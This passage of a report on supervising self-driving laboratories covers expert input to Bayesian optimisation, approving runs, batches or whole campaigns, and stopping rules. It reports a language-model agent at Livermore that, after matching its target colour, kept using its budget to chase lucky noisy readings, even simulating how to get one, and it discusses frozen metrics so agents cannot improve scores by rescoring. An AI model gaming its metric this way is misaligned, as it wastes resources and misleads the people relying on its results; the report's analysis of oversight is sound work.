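### Overriding or rejecting a proposal

*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that gives the expert even more freedom. The software offers candidates, and the expert either selects one or rejects them all and suggests another. The laboratory runs the chosen experiment and adds the result to the data, and the surrogate model learns from it whether the software or the expert proposed the experiment.

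This is an approval step, so it adds a delay. It is most useful when the expert knows something the model can't represent, for example, that a solvent bottle has been open for a week. It is least useful late in a campaign, because results from the plasma-etching game suggest that a person who overrules the algorithm during fine-tuning tends to raise the cost.

A rejection produces no measurement, so if the software only removes the rejected candidate, its next proposal is likely to be very similar. If the chemist rejects 120 °C, for example, the software proposes 119 °C, and she has to keep rejecting proposals until it reaches 110 °C. An override screen should therefore ask for the reason and, where possible, turn it into a rule. The chemist would enter "nothing above 110 °C" once, and the rule would still apply when she was away.

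### Changing limits and targets during a campaign

Some knowledge emerges only when results come in. The Boston University team that printed and crushed plastic structures improved its campaign by changing how the laboratory worked, without choosing individual experiments. This requires a scientist to follow the whole campaign, which may take more thought than picking from a list, but the scientist does not have to give an answer before every run.

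Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, give the scientist a drawing tool for this purpose. A phase map shows which crystal structure a mixture of elements forms at each composition. Their software measures a composition by X-ray diffraction, groups similar patterns, predicts the structure at unmeasured compositions and next measures the one it is least sure about. It calculates that uncertainty as entropy,

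$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of structure $k$. A composition with a 50% chance of each of two structures has an entropy of 0.69, and one with a 95% chance of one of them has 0.20. The software would measure the first.

The scientist can press a button at any point to give feedback. The software then finishes the current iteration, shows the latest map and waits while the scientist draws. Feedback is optional, but the laboratory cannot continue until the drawing is finished.

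If the scientist outlines an area that probably contains a single structure, the software changes its estimate of how much one measurement reveals about another composition:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \beta_x\,k(x_i, x_j) + \beta_v\,g(x_i, x_j)$$

The term $k$ is large when two compositions are close together. The term $g$ is 1 if both lie inside the outline or both lie outside it, and 0 otherwise. A large $\beta_v$ relative to $\beta_x$ means the scientist is confident. Adams and colleagues set $\beta_v$ and $\beta_x$ equal in their examples. If the scientist draws a line as a boundary between structures, $g$ is 1 when both compositions lie on the same side of the line, and 0 otherwise.

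A third kind of drawing marks a region of interest. The software multiplies the acquisition function by 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so the next measurements all fall within it. A gentler version adds a bonus inside the region but still lets the software choose points outside it. The operator of an automated microscope could, for example, draw a box around a crack to keep the next scans there.

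Adams and colleagues tested the drawings on existing data for mixtures of iron, gallium and palladium, after only five simulated measurements. They report a significant improvement from appropriate input. But they drew shapes similar to those in the known map, so the test shows what good advice can do, not how often a scientist would give it. Bad advice could be hard to detect, because outlining an area as a single structure lowers the software's uncertainty there and makes the software less likely to take measurements that would reveal a mistake.

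People can also change the goal. Adams and colleagues mention an early autonomous system for growing carbon nanotubes whose users regularly updated the design goals to keep the search from settling on a local optimum.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to cell cultures that produce medicines. The software plots predicted product against uncertainty instead of combining them into one score. It then shows the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without losing on the other. In the yield example, 70 °C drops out because 90 °C has a higher predicted yield and the same uncertainty. That leaves 90 °C (predicted yield 62%, uncertainty 3 points) and 120 °C (50%, 12 points) on the front.

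The expert then sets limits on the chart and can change them after each round. A minimum predicted yield of 55% would remove 120 °C, and a minimum uncertainty of 5 points would remove 90 °C. Additional axes can show the probability that a recipe meets quality requirements and how well it tolerates small errors in its settings. The expert picks a batch from what remains or lets the software pick it.

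A minimum predicted yield can rule out exploration, just as a reviewer can by rejecting every low prediction. Stricker and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated culture with eight settings, and it did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge. They say they designed it to let experts see the trade-offs and act on them, not to outperform Bayesian optimisation in general.

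### How far a no-harm guarantee protects a short campaign

Experts are sometimes wrong, so several of these methods come with a no-harm guarantee, a proof that bad advice cannot make an optimiser worse in the long run than it would be with none. Adachi and colleagues designed their system, CoExBO, to keep this guarantee while involving the scientist in every experiment. In each round, it offers two candidates. One has the highest ordinary upper confidence bound, and the other has the highest bound after the software factors in what it has learned about the scientist's preferences. The software shows how much each ingredient contributed to each score, the scientist picks a candidate, and the laboratory runs it.

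To calculate the second candidate, CoExBO treats the preferences as another prediction of the result and takes a weighted average:

$$\mu_{\text{combined}} = w\,\mu_{\text{expert}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{model}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + v + \gamma t^2}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the experiment, $\gamma$ sets how fast the expert's weight fades, and $v$ is the variance of the expert's prediction divided by that of the surrogate. If the scientist's answers have been few or contradictory, $v$ is large and the expert's weight is small from the start. Even with perfectly consistent answers, the weight can't exceed $1/(1+\gamma t^2)$. The table shows this limit for $\gamma = 0.01$, the value Adachi and colleagues used, next to the exponent on the prior in the πBO example.

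| Experiment | Highest possible expert weight in CoExBO | Exponent on the prior in πBO, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The proof compares the regret of the two candidates in a single round. If the expert's view is good, meaning the true result lies within the error band of the combined prediction, the upper bound on regret is lower than without advice. If the view is bad, the bound rises by an amount that depends on how far the advice moved the prediction. As $t$ grows, the expert's weight approaches zero and the ratio between the two regrets approaches 1.

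That guarantee concerns very large $t$, and a campaign of 30 experiments may end before it offers much protection. If bad advice wastes 12 experiments, that is about 1% of a campaign of 1,000 but 40% of a campaign of 30, and the guarantee holds in both cases. Adachi and colleagues say that it applies when $\gamma t^2$ is much larger than 1 and that "short-term performance may not match" that of the ordinary method. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, $\gamma t^2$ reaches 1 at the tenth experiment and only 9 at the thirtieth. The ceiling on the expert's weight averages 0.4 over those 30 experiments.

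For πBO with expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues proved a limit that applies at every step. The worst-case loss after $n$ experiments is at most

$$C_n = \left(\frac{\max \pi}{\min \pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the loss without a prior. The prior in the yield example varies only by a factor of 6, so $C_{30}$ is 1.2, which is reassuring. But the factor grows quickly with the number of settings. Many of the priors in their tests were bell curves with a standard deviation of a quarter of each setting's range. If such a curve peaks in the middle of the range, it is about 7.4 times as high there as at the edges. With four settings the ratio is about 3,000, and $C_{30}$ is 2.2. With 11 settings, as in the plasma-etching game, $C_{30}$ is 9. These are limits on the worst case, and most campaigns would lose less, but a limit of nine times the normal loss is little comfort to someone with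 30 wafers.

The tests of πBO and CoExBO were also not designed to measure the damage that wrong expert input does at experiment 30. The tests of πBO with wrong priors ran for 100 trials. Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with simulated users who deliberately gave wrong answers, and judged the outcome after 100 experiments, when the user's weight was at most 0.01. The result was within the statistical error of the ordinary method.

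The evidence that good advice helps comes from short campaigns. Four battery researchers used CoExBO on two electrolyte design problems, with about 40 experiments per run, and CoExBO found good mixtures faster than eight alternatives. The researchers also chose more accurately when they saw the explanations. One participant relied heavily on the software's suggestions at first, while another stuck to their own preferences even as the surrogate improved. Because only four people took part, the result may not carry over to other teams.

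Luna Gutierrez and colleagues developed a successor to CoExBO for laser fusion, where researchers compress a fuel pellet with laser pulses. A facility typically fires 5 to 10 shots a day, and researchers get only a few experimental days a year. The new system keeps the $\gamma t^2$ fading but uses expected improvement and a surrogate already trained on related tasks. As in CoExBO, an expert chooses between two explained candidates. Waiting for that choice probably adds little delay when shots are an hour or more apart. The guarantee still applies only in the long run, however, and a three-day campaign would include just 15 to 30 experiments, so the surrogate's earlier training may protect it more than the guarantee does.

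*LLINBO* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a system that can adopt or discard a language model's suggestion at each step, and calls it "a minimal, worst-case guarantee".

A laboratory with a short campaign can also limit the damage by making the advice fade faster. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the expert's weight is at most 0.29 by the fifth experiment and 0.09 by the tenth, although good advice then has less time to help. Another option is to let the optimiser choose every second experiment without advice. After 30 experiments it would have made 15 unadvised choices, so the laboratory should usually do about as well as in an unadvised campaign of 15, however bad the advice. Adachi and colleagues object to running both sides' choices because whenever one side is better, the other's experiments are wasted. In a short campaign, that waste may be acceptable in return for protection that doesn't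 depend on running many experiments.

### Feedback that the laboratory doesn't wait for

CoExBO requires an expert to make a choice before every experiment, so a fast platform would spend most of its time waiting. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) tested whether occasional advice could help without making the laboratory wait.

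The system runs two separate computing threads. The first is the ordinary optimisation loop, which fits the surrogate to the results so far, loads the latest preference model, chooses and runs the next experiment, and adds the result to the data. The second thread shows pairs of experiments from the data to the expert. Whenever the expert labels some pairs, this thread updates the preference model, a Bradley–Terry model, and stores it for the first thread to load. If the expert stops labelling, the first thread keeps using the last stored version.

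The first thread ranks candidates by

$$a(x) = \hat f(x) + \gamma\,\hat r(x).$$

The prediction $\hat f$ is drawn at random from the surrogate, as in the asynchronous method of Kandasamy and colleagues, and the preference score $\hat r$ is drawn the same way from the preference model. Drawing at random makes the software explore, because an uncertain candidate sometimes gets a high value. The user sets $\gamma$ according to how much the expert's opinion should count.

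Suppose the software draws predicted yields of 61% for 90 °C and 64% for 120 °C, and the preference scores are 1 and −1.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the totals are 62 and 62.5, so the laboratory runs the experiment at 120 °C. With $\gamma = 2$, the totals are 63 and 61, so it runs the experiment at 90 °C. The right $\gamma$ depends on the units of the result, because the same preferences would far outweigh the predictions if the laboratory recorded yields as fractions instead of percentages.

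Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on four artificial functions with six or ten variables, using either a Gaussian process or a neural network as the surrogate. In each iteration, the optimiser received three labelled pairs with a fixed probability. Even when that probability was 10%, which gave fewer than 100 labelled pairs on average, feedback significantly improved the Gaussian process's results on all four functions. Feedback generally improved the neural network's results too, but made them worse on the Hartmann function. Kristiadi and colleagues think this happened because $\gamma$ stayed at 1 throughout, and suggest reducing it as results accumulate.

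No real expert took part. In the tests on speed, a formula always marked the experiment closer to the true optimum as the better of each pair. Real chemists would not know the optimum, and they contradict each other and themselves, so the gains are probably close to the best that this amount of feedback could give.

Another test gave the simulated expert a preference that conflicted with the objective, as when a chemist wants molecules that are easy to make even if they perform less well. The feedback pulled the search towards the preferred region, more strongly when given in 25% of iterations than in 10%. For three sets of drug candidates, the feedback came from the preference model that Choung and colleagues had trained on the judgements of the 35 Novartis chemists. Kristiadi and colleagues again conclude that a little feedback is enough to influence the search. The objective for these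 sets was a docking score, a computer's estimate of how well a molecule fits its target, so nobody made or tested a compound.

They also tried a standard algorithm for picking the most informative pairs to show the expert, but it did worse than picking pairs at random. Random picking also makes the method easier to set up.

On a fast platform, the time saved could be large. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. Feedback in 10% of iterations would mean about 12 short sessions of three comparisons each, or roughly one session an hour, and the platform would keep running during them.

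### Why advice is not authorisation

In that 12-hour campaign, the platform would run all 120 experiments without anyone approving any of them. If a chemist realised halfway through that one solvent mixture attacks the pump seals, she could lower its preference score by marking it as the worse option in every pair. But the software would still choose the mixture if its predicted yield were high enough.

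A better preference model would not solve this, because the guarantees against bad advice depend on the software being able to override it. Hvarfner and colleagues require a prior above zero everywhere, so that any experiment remains possible. Giroux and colleagues never let the multiplier fall below 0.1, and CoExBO gradually phases out the advice. These measures protect a laboratory from an expert who is wrong about where the best yield lies, but not from an experiment that the expert has correctly identified as dangerous.

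A hard limit can forbid an experiment. For example, setting the acquisition function to zero above 110 °C stops the software from proposing experiments in that range while the limit applies. But a mistaken limit can permanently hide the best result, so a laboratory should reserve hard limits for preventing danger and damage, and express hunches as priors or preferences. A hard limit also works only for quantities that the software controls or measures. It can't exclude a contaminated bottle unless someone has entered the contamination in the system.

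Buyers of optimisation software should ask whether its constraints apply to every experiment or only to the final recipe. Stricker and colleagues distinguish constrained Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a final recipe that meets the requirements, from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which every experiment must meet them with high probability. Constrained optimisation may break a pressure limit several times while it learns where the limit is, and safe optimisation still has a small chance of breaking it.

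The table compares the methods for a campaign of 30 experiments.

| Method | What the scientist does | When the laboratory waits | Can it stop a given experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | States a belief once | Before the start | No |
| Preferences in the background | Compares pairs when convenient | Never | No |
| Choice from a list | Makes 30 choices | Before every experiment | Only by choosing another |
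| Override | Makes 30 reviews | Before every experiment | Yes |
| Hard limit | Sets it once and revises it if needed | Before the start and during revisions | Yes, if the experiment breaks the limit |

A laboratory can combine these methods, for example by setting hard limits for safety, starting with a prior and collecting preferences in the background, so that the robot would rarely have to wait. If the risks call for a named person to take responsibility, that person still has to authorise the work, but could approve a batch or a whole campaign at once.

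## Approving single experiments, batches or whole campaigns

Approving a batch or a whole campaign at once lets the equipment work through nights and weekends, but more runs can go wrong before anyone notices.

### One week under each arrangement

Suppose each run of a reactor lasts 15 minutes, including preparation and measurement. A robot can load it day and night. The scientist who approves the runs works from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday.

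If she approves each run separately and takes five minutes each time, a cycle lasts 20 minutes, and the reactor completes 24 runs a day, or about 120 a week. If she approves 32 runs at 09:00 and another 32 at 17:00, each batch keeps the reactor busy for eight hours. The reactor then completes 320 runs a week and is idle from 01:00 to 09:00 and at weekends. One approval for the whole campaign lets the reactor run all 168 hours of the week and complete up to 672 runs.

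| Unit of approval | Runs per week | Approvals per week | Results still missing when the model chooses | Most runs a fault can spoil before someone looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | About 120 | 120 | None | 1 |
| Batch of 32 | 320 | 10 | Up to 31 | 32 |
| Campaign | Up to 672 | 1 | None | 256 |

The last column assumes that the scientist checks the results of a running campaign every working day. The worst case is then a fault that begins at 17:00 on Friday and goes unnoticed for 64 hours.

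The reviewer's absence on nights and weekends prevents 512 runs a week, far more than the 40 lost to her five-minute reviews. Even if approving a run took no time, single approvals would still allow only 160 runs a week.

Few laboratories will reach the 672. *La Agente Óptima* describes a flow-chemistry campaign in which an AI agent managed the experiments for 128 hours, but the equipment was in use for only 34 of them. Nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation accounted for most of the idle time.

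Approving a whole campaign, unlike approving a fixed batch, doesn't have to reduce what the model learns, because the model can use each result to choose the next run.

The main drawback of approving a whole campaign is that nobody filters out bad proposals. Even so, to produce as many useful findings as the campaign, a scientist who approved single runs would have to increase the share of useful runs by a factor of 5.6, and one who approved batches by a factor of 2.1. The reviewer in the earlier break-even example increased it by a factor of 1.73. But if the laboratory has only enough starting material for 120 runs, it will complete 120 under any of the arrangements, and her selection would then produce more useful findings.

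Approving experiments one at a time takes ten hours of her week and interrupts her 120 times. Reviewing 320 runs in batches with the same care would take almost 27 hours. If she spends half an hour on each batch instead, the total is five hours, but each run gets less than a minute. With a campaign, she might spend two hours setting the limits and 15 minutes each morning reading results.

Daily reading can catch mistakes that no automatic limit covers. In the catalysis study that *La Agente Óptima* cites, a language model reasoned for about an hour, a small fraction of the time human experts needed. It concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two independent model runs.

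It is uncertain how often a person should check a campaign. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes AI agents doing computational research, suggests a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments. In one of its campaigns, an agent spent 14 of 50 experiments on a family of methods that never improved the result. On the reactor that takes 15 minutes per experiment, a person would check every four or five hours, and the reactor could keep running during the check.

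### Choosing the size of a batch

The scientist could also size each batch to last until she returns. If she approved 32 runs each morning, 64 each evening from Monday to Thursday and 256 on Friday evening, the reactor would never stop, and the week would again produce 672 runs. But the software would have to choose all 256 of Friday evening's runs before any of them had produced a result.

How much large batches harm the search depends on the problem. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* (2020), a study of computer screening for drug candidates, warns that choosing everything in one round can give poor results, and its own searches used batches of one-sixth of the total. By contrast, *ChemBOMAS* (2025), which combines language models with Bayesian optimisation, found that batch size made little difference on several sets of reaction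 data, even when the largest batches were eight times the smallest. These tests looked up existing data, so they show how batch size affects the search but not how it affects the working day.

Batch size doesn't have to be fixed. In *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Azimi, Jalali and Fern (2011) noticed that the result of one experiment would sometimes hardly change the choice of the next. Their algorithm groups such experiments together and uses smaller batches when the results matter more. On eight real and synthetic test problems, this saved a lot of time with little loss of performance. A scientist could therefore approve "up to 32 runs" and let the software stop early when it needs results.

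Near-duplicates are easier to see when reviewing a batch than when reviewing single runs. Five recipes set one degree apart may look reasonable individually but wasteful side by side. If the reviewer removes some of them, the software should choose the batch again. Yu and colleagues describe a common way of building a batch in which the software assumes a plausible outcome for each experiment already in it before choosing the next, so some later choices may no longer make sense once earlier experiments are removed.

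On a reactor that does one run at a time, a fixed list also wastes information, because by the tenth run the software has nine results it isn't allowed to use. She could instead approve a pool of 64 recipes and let the software choose any 32 of them, in any order. She would still have looked at every recipe that could run, and the software could use each result to choose the next recipe.

### One approval for a campaign in Toronto

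*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind of arrangement at the University of Toronto. The researchers wanted to know which oxidant best turns p-toluidine into an azo dye. A language-model agent proposed the design, and chemists reviewed it. The plate had 28 wells, or small reaction vessels, of which 24 held six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four were controls. People prepared the plate by hand and left it to react for 16 hours.

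The agent's job was to measure the finished samples by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass. Each measurement, called an injection, uses a tiny amount of one sample. The agent drafted limits that the researcher could accept or refuse on an approval card. The card covered the objective, the metric, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on a separate control before the agent could use the instrument.

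After that, no one had to approve individual injections. The agent chose a well, and software checked the request against the approved limits and the state of the instrument. If the request passed, the instrument ran it. When the data arrived, the agent analysed them, recorded the result and decided whether to run another well, run a repeat or end the campaign.

The campaign used 20 injections. Another 12 took place outside it, 11 of them before the approval. Together they gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength produced the most dye, about 30% of the theoretical maximum, and no other oxidant system produced a tenth as much. Integrating the measurements separately in the instrument maker's software gave the same top result, and three chemists agreed with how the agent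 had identified the product.

The researcher sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed its own approval, the researcher would have had to interrupt what they were doing or the wells would have been delayed.

Of the agent's 465 tool calls (requests to read data, run analyses or use equipment), the software refused or deferred 12. Six would have repeated a request or queued a well that was already waiting. Three concerned an instrument that was busy or had a full queue. Two would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment, and one was an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had enabled it. None was an attempt to use an unapproved method or exceed the budget, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well the checks would stop such an attempt.

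About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, outside the approval workflow. The campaign stayed within the original 20 injections anyway, but if anyone with access to the record can change a limit, the approval card no longer shows what somebody authorised.

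The request also left the agent with less to decide. It could choose the order of the wells and which ones to repeat, but it couldn't skip any. A batch approval for all 28 wells, with a few spare injections for repeats, would have allowed almost the same work.

### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

To test the agent's choices, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored measurement for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets of 1 to 28 injections.

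| Budget of injections | Simulated campaigns | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that random picks include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 to 24 | 10 | 10 | 43% to 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 12 injections or more, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly. However, random choice is a weak baseline. The wells formed a grid of oxidants and strengths, so a simple rule such as "test each oxidant once, then explore the best one" might have done as well. Liu and colleagues did not test such rules or Bayesian optimisation.

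With a budget of 28, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at its 21st injection, even though it had been instructed to use as few injections as possible. This was a single campaign, but it suggests that a generous budget can change how an agent searches as well as how long it can continue. Someone who raises a budget halfway through, as happened in the physical campaign, may therefore affect the search more than they expect.

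In campaigns with budgets of 8 to 24 injections, the agent spent a total of 10 to 24 minutes reasoning. Each injection took 15 minutes of simulated measurement, or two to six hours per campaign, so even the longest reasoning total was less than the time needed for two injections. Having a person approve each injection would have added 40 minutes to two hours per campaign, assuming each approval took five minutes and someone was always available.

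That last figure is an estimate, because Liu and colleagues did not compare their setup with approval of each injection. The study shows that an agent can keep an instrument working for hours under a single approval, but it doesn't measure how much time this saves. It covers one plate, one instrument and one language model. The agent ran no reactions, so a bad choice would have wasted only some instrument time and a trace of sample. The same approval would carry more risk in a laboratory where the agent decides what to mix and heat, and the checks in Toronto did not assess chemical hazards.

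### What a campaign approval must state

A reviewer who approves a whole campaign has to settle in advance the questions that would otherwise be settled run by run. The table shows an example of such an approval, with invented numbers, for a reaction whose catalyst decomposes at 110 °C. The campaign is meant to run from Friday evening to Monday morning.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the recipe with the highest yield; no need to map the whole range |
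| Metric and method | Yield, measured by one named method that stays the same throughout |
| Allowed range | 60 to 105 °C, 1 to 5% catalyst, four named solvents |
| Budget | 200 runs, 40 g of starting material, no new runs after Monday 09:00 |
| Failed measurements | Repeat once, then record as missing |
| Stopping conditions | Three runs of one recipe average above 90%; no improvement in 40 runs; budget used up |
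| Renewed review | Five zero yields in a row; reference recipe off its usual value; best recipes at the edge of the range |
| People | Who approved it, who is on call, who can stop it and who can amend it |

The objective should specify whether speed or coverage matters more, since the Toronto agent behaved differently when it was able to measure everything. The metric has to stay fixed so that the agent can't make its results look better by changing how it scores them. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) lets an agent change the experiment but requires it to judge each change by a frozen metric. One of its campaigns ran 151 experiments on live equipment in 20.8 hours. If each experiment had needed a five-minute approval during office hours, the same work would have taken more than four working days.

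The allowed range needs to cover combinations as well as single settings, because a solvent that is safe at 60 °C may boil at 100 °C. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, writes the range as a list of conditions that must all hold:

$$c_i(x) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $x$ describes the state of the equipment and materials. For a limit of 105 °C, the condition would be $c(x) = T - 105$, which is positive as soon as the temperature $T$ exceeds the limit. The framework checks the whole path to the target state, not just the target. If the heater overshoots by 8 degrees on its way to 105 °C, it reaches 113 °C and destroys the catalyst. The approval should therefore set the highest temperature the software may request low enough to leave room for the overshoot.

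The rule for recording failed measurements can misdirect a whole campaign. In another experiment in *La Agente Óptima*, the agent looked for a liquid mixture whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. A person approved the work in small steps. The program recorded every failure as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value. After an impossible recipe with 60% ethanol received that score, the optimiser kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol. Later, a shifted lamp spoiled two measurements at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program recorded those as 180° too. The agent eventually recognised the mistake and proposed treating failures as missing data, and the operator agreed. Frequent approvals hadn't prevented the problem because each proposed recipe looked acceptable and the error was in how the program recorded the results.

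### When to stop, and when to call someone back

A stopping condition ends a campaign, while a trigger for renewed review pauses it until a person decides how to continue.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a budget alone isn't enough. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a robot mixed food dyes to match a target colour, measured at three wavelengths. A language-model agent chose the recipes in three campaigns of 48 runs, with no human intervention. Each run took about 4.5 minutes, and the agent took 19 seconds on average to choose the next recipe.

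The agent matched its targets within measurement error after 10, 23 and 11 runs. It then used the rest of each budget, mostly on near-identical recipes, to try to get a better score from random noise. In one campaign it ran simulations to find the best way to get a lucky reading. Stopping each campaign at the first match would have cut the total from 144 runs to 44 and saved about eight hours.

If a campaign stops at the first good reading, that reading may be lucky too, so the table above requires three runs of the same recipe and uses their average. A target can also be out of reach, so an approval needs a limit on runs without improvement. In one of three comparison campaigns, ordinary Bayesian optimisation never matched its target colour in 48 runs.

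For renewed review, a run of failures is the most obvious trigger. The agent in the flow-chemistry campaign would have halted after five zero yields in a row, because such a streak suggests a broken instrument. Whether five is the right number depends on how often a working system gives zero. If each run has a probability $q$ of yielding nothing, the average number of runs before $k$ zeros occur in a row by chance is

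$$N = \frac{1 - q^k}{(1-q)\,q^k}.$$

With $q$ at 10% and $k$ at 5, a false alarm would come about once in 110,000 runs. But when people directed a campaign on the same reaction and platform, 27 of 50 experiments gave zero yield. At that rate, five in a row would occur about every 45 runs, and the laboratory would need a streak of ten to cut false alarms to about one in 1,000 runs. The formula treats runs as independent, but an optimiser often tries similar recipes one after another, so real streaks would be more common.

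Slow changes are harder to notice. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists drifting instruments, ageing reagents and differences between deliveries among the reasons why a model that worked at the start may later give misleading predictions. One check is to repeat a known recipe every 30 runs, which would use 22 of the 672 runs in the week, or 3%. If the campaign pauses whenever the recipe's yield is more than two standard deviations from its usual value, normal variation alone will cause about one false alarm a week. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces this to about one every four months, but a small drift may go unnoticed for longer.

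A person should also look again if the best recipes lie at the edge of the allowed range, because a better one may lie outside it, where the software isn't authorized to go. The droplet experiment ended with its best result, 67.8°, at the highest ethanol content the equipment could prepare. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with those ingredients and recommended changing them. Replacing a part, opening a new delivery of catalyst or updating the AI model should also prompt a review, because the approval was based on the old ones.

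If nobody is on call, a trigger that stops the 15-minute reactor at 18:00 on Friday will lose the laboratory 252 runs by Monday morning. The reactor should stay stopped if a leak is suspected. If the search has only stalled, the approval could let the software move on to a reserve list of recipes that the scientist has already accepted.

Laboratories should test their stopping controls before the first unattended weekend. In Toronto, nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, and Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested a trigger that pauses the work for a human decision. Their emergency stop blocks new injections but lets a running one finish. Letting a small injection finish is harmless, but a heated reactor needs a control that also brings the current run to a safe state.

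### Changing the limits of a running campaign

Scientists will want to change limits as they learn, and if the approval system doesn't allow for this, they may be tempted to work around it, as happened in Toronto. Each amendment should record the old and new limits, the reason, the time and the person who agreed. The agent may propose a change but should not be able to make one.

A tighter limit can take effect at once. If a chemist learns on Saturday that a solvent attacks the pump seals, she should be able to exclude it remotely. Loosening a limit should require the same review as the original approval. This includes raising the budget, since a larger budget allows more mistakes as well as more runs.

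A change of objective is better handled by starting a new campaign with the existing data. The flow-chemistry agent first optimised for both yield and economical use of reagents, and reached a best yield of 48.5%. When the operator then decided that only yield mattered, the agent set up a new campaign with all the valid results so far and reached 58.8% within three further experiments. No experiments had to be repeated, and the records show which ones served which aim.

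### When to return to batches or single approvals

Single approvals suit the first runs on a new system, because wrong units, swapped bottles and badly set limits tend to show up then. They also reduce throughput very little. If the scientist approves the first ten runs of the week one by one on Monday morning and then releases the campaign, the reactor completes about 668 runs instead of 672.

Single approvals also suit experiments that can't be undone, use up something scarce, or take so long that a few hours' wait hardly matters, like the eight-day measurements at Argonne. Single approvals are needed, too, for dangers that a hard limit can't cover, such as a contaminated bottle.

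Approving experiments in batches makes sense when they start together anyway. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* describes a system that proposed 48 battery electrolytes at a time. If a technician has to load each set, a scientist can review it during the loading. Some platforms include a similar check even when software chooses every experiment. The flow-chemistry platform, for example, would not start until a technician had confirmed that the right vials were in the right places.

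A laboratory can also combine the arrangements within one campaign by letting the software run freely in an inner range and requiring approval for each experiment in an outer range. If 5% of the proposals in a 672-run week fell in the outer range, the scientist would have about 34 to review. The reactor could continue with inner-range experiments while she reviewed them.

*Safe-SDL* proposes giving a system more freedom once it has run without an incident, typically for hundreds of operations, and automatically returning it to closer supervision after an incident or a broken limit. People would have to find the cause and verify the fix before the system regained its freedom. Hundreds of operations may be too few for a fast platform. Even 300 runs without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of 1%, which would mean almost seven incidents in a 672-run week. That rate might be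 acceptable for spoiled samples, but not for fires.

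## Checking that the review is more than a formality

A scientist can end up approving everything without really checking it, whether she approves single runs, batches or campaigns. The equipment still waits for her answer, but her approval no longer keeps bad experiments out, so $F$ in the break-even formula has fallen to 1.

### How a review loses its value

The most obvious reason a review becomes a formality is volume. A scientist with two hours a day for reviews can spend six minutes on each of 20 proposals, but only 30 seconds on each of 240. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes monitoring software for liquid-handling robots, argues that no human can audit every well at scale. It also warns that some mistakes in a robot's instructions pass every check of the code. For example, an instruction to heat a plate for 30 hours instead of 30 minutes may be valid code, and a hurried reviewer who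 only confirms that the file loads will miss it.

A reviewer who is short of time may also rely on the model's explanation for its proposal. The explanation can be useful, but if the proposal is bad, the explanation may be wrong too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A chemist can look up a solvent's boiling point in a minute, but checking a claimed trend across 300 earlier runs might take her an afternoon.

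A scientist who has found nothing wrong with 100 proposals in a row may reasonably come to trust them and start to skim. But even if 3% of proposals are flawed, a run of 100 will contain no flawed ones about one time in 20. She may also have missed flaws in the 100 she checked.

### Evidence from experts who reviewed AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. There seem to be no controlled studies of it among scientists approving AI-proposed experiments. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where experts also judge a machine's recommendations.

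In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right.

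| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to |
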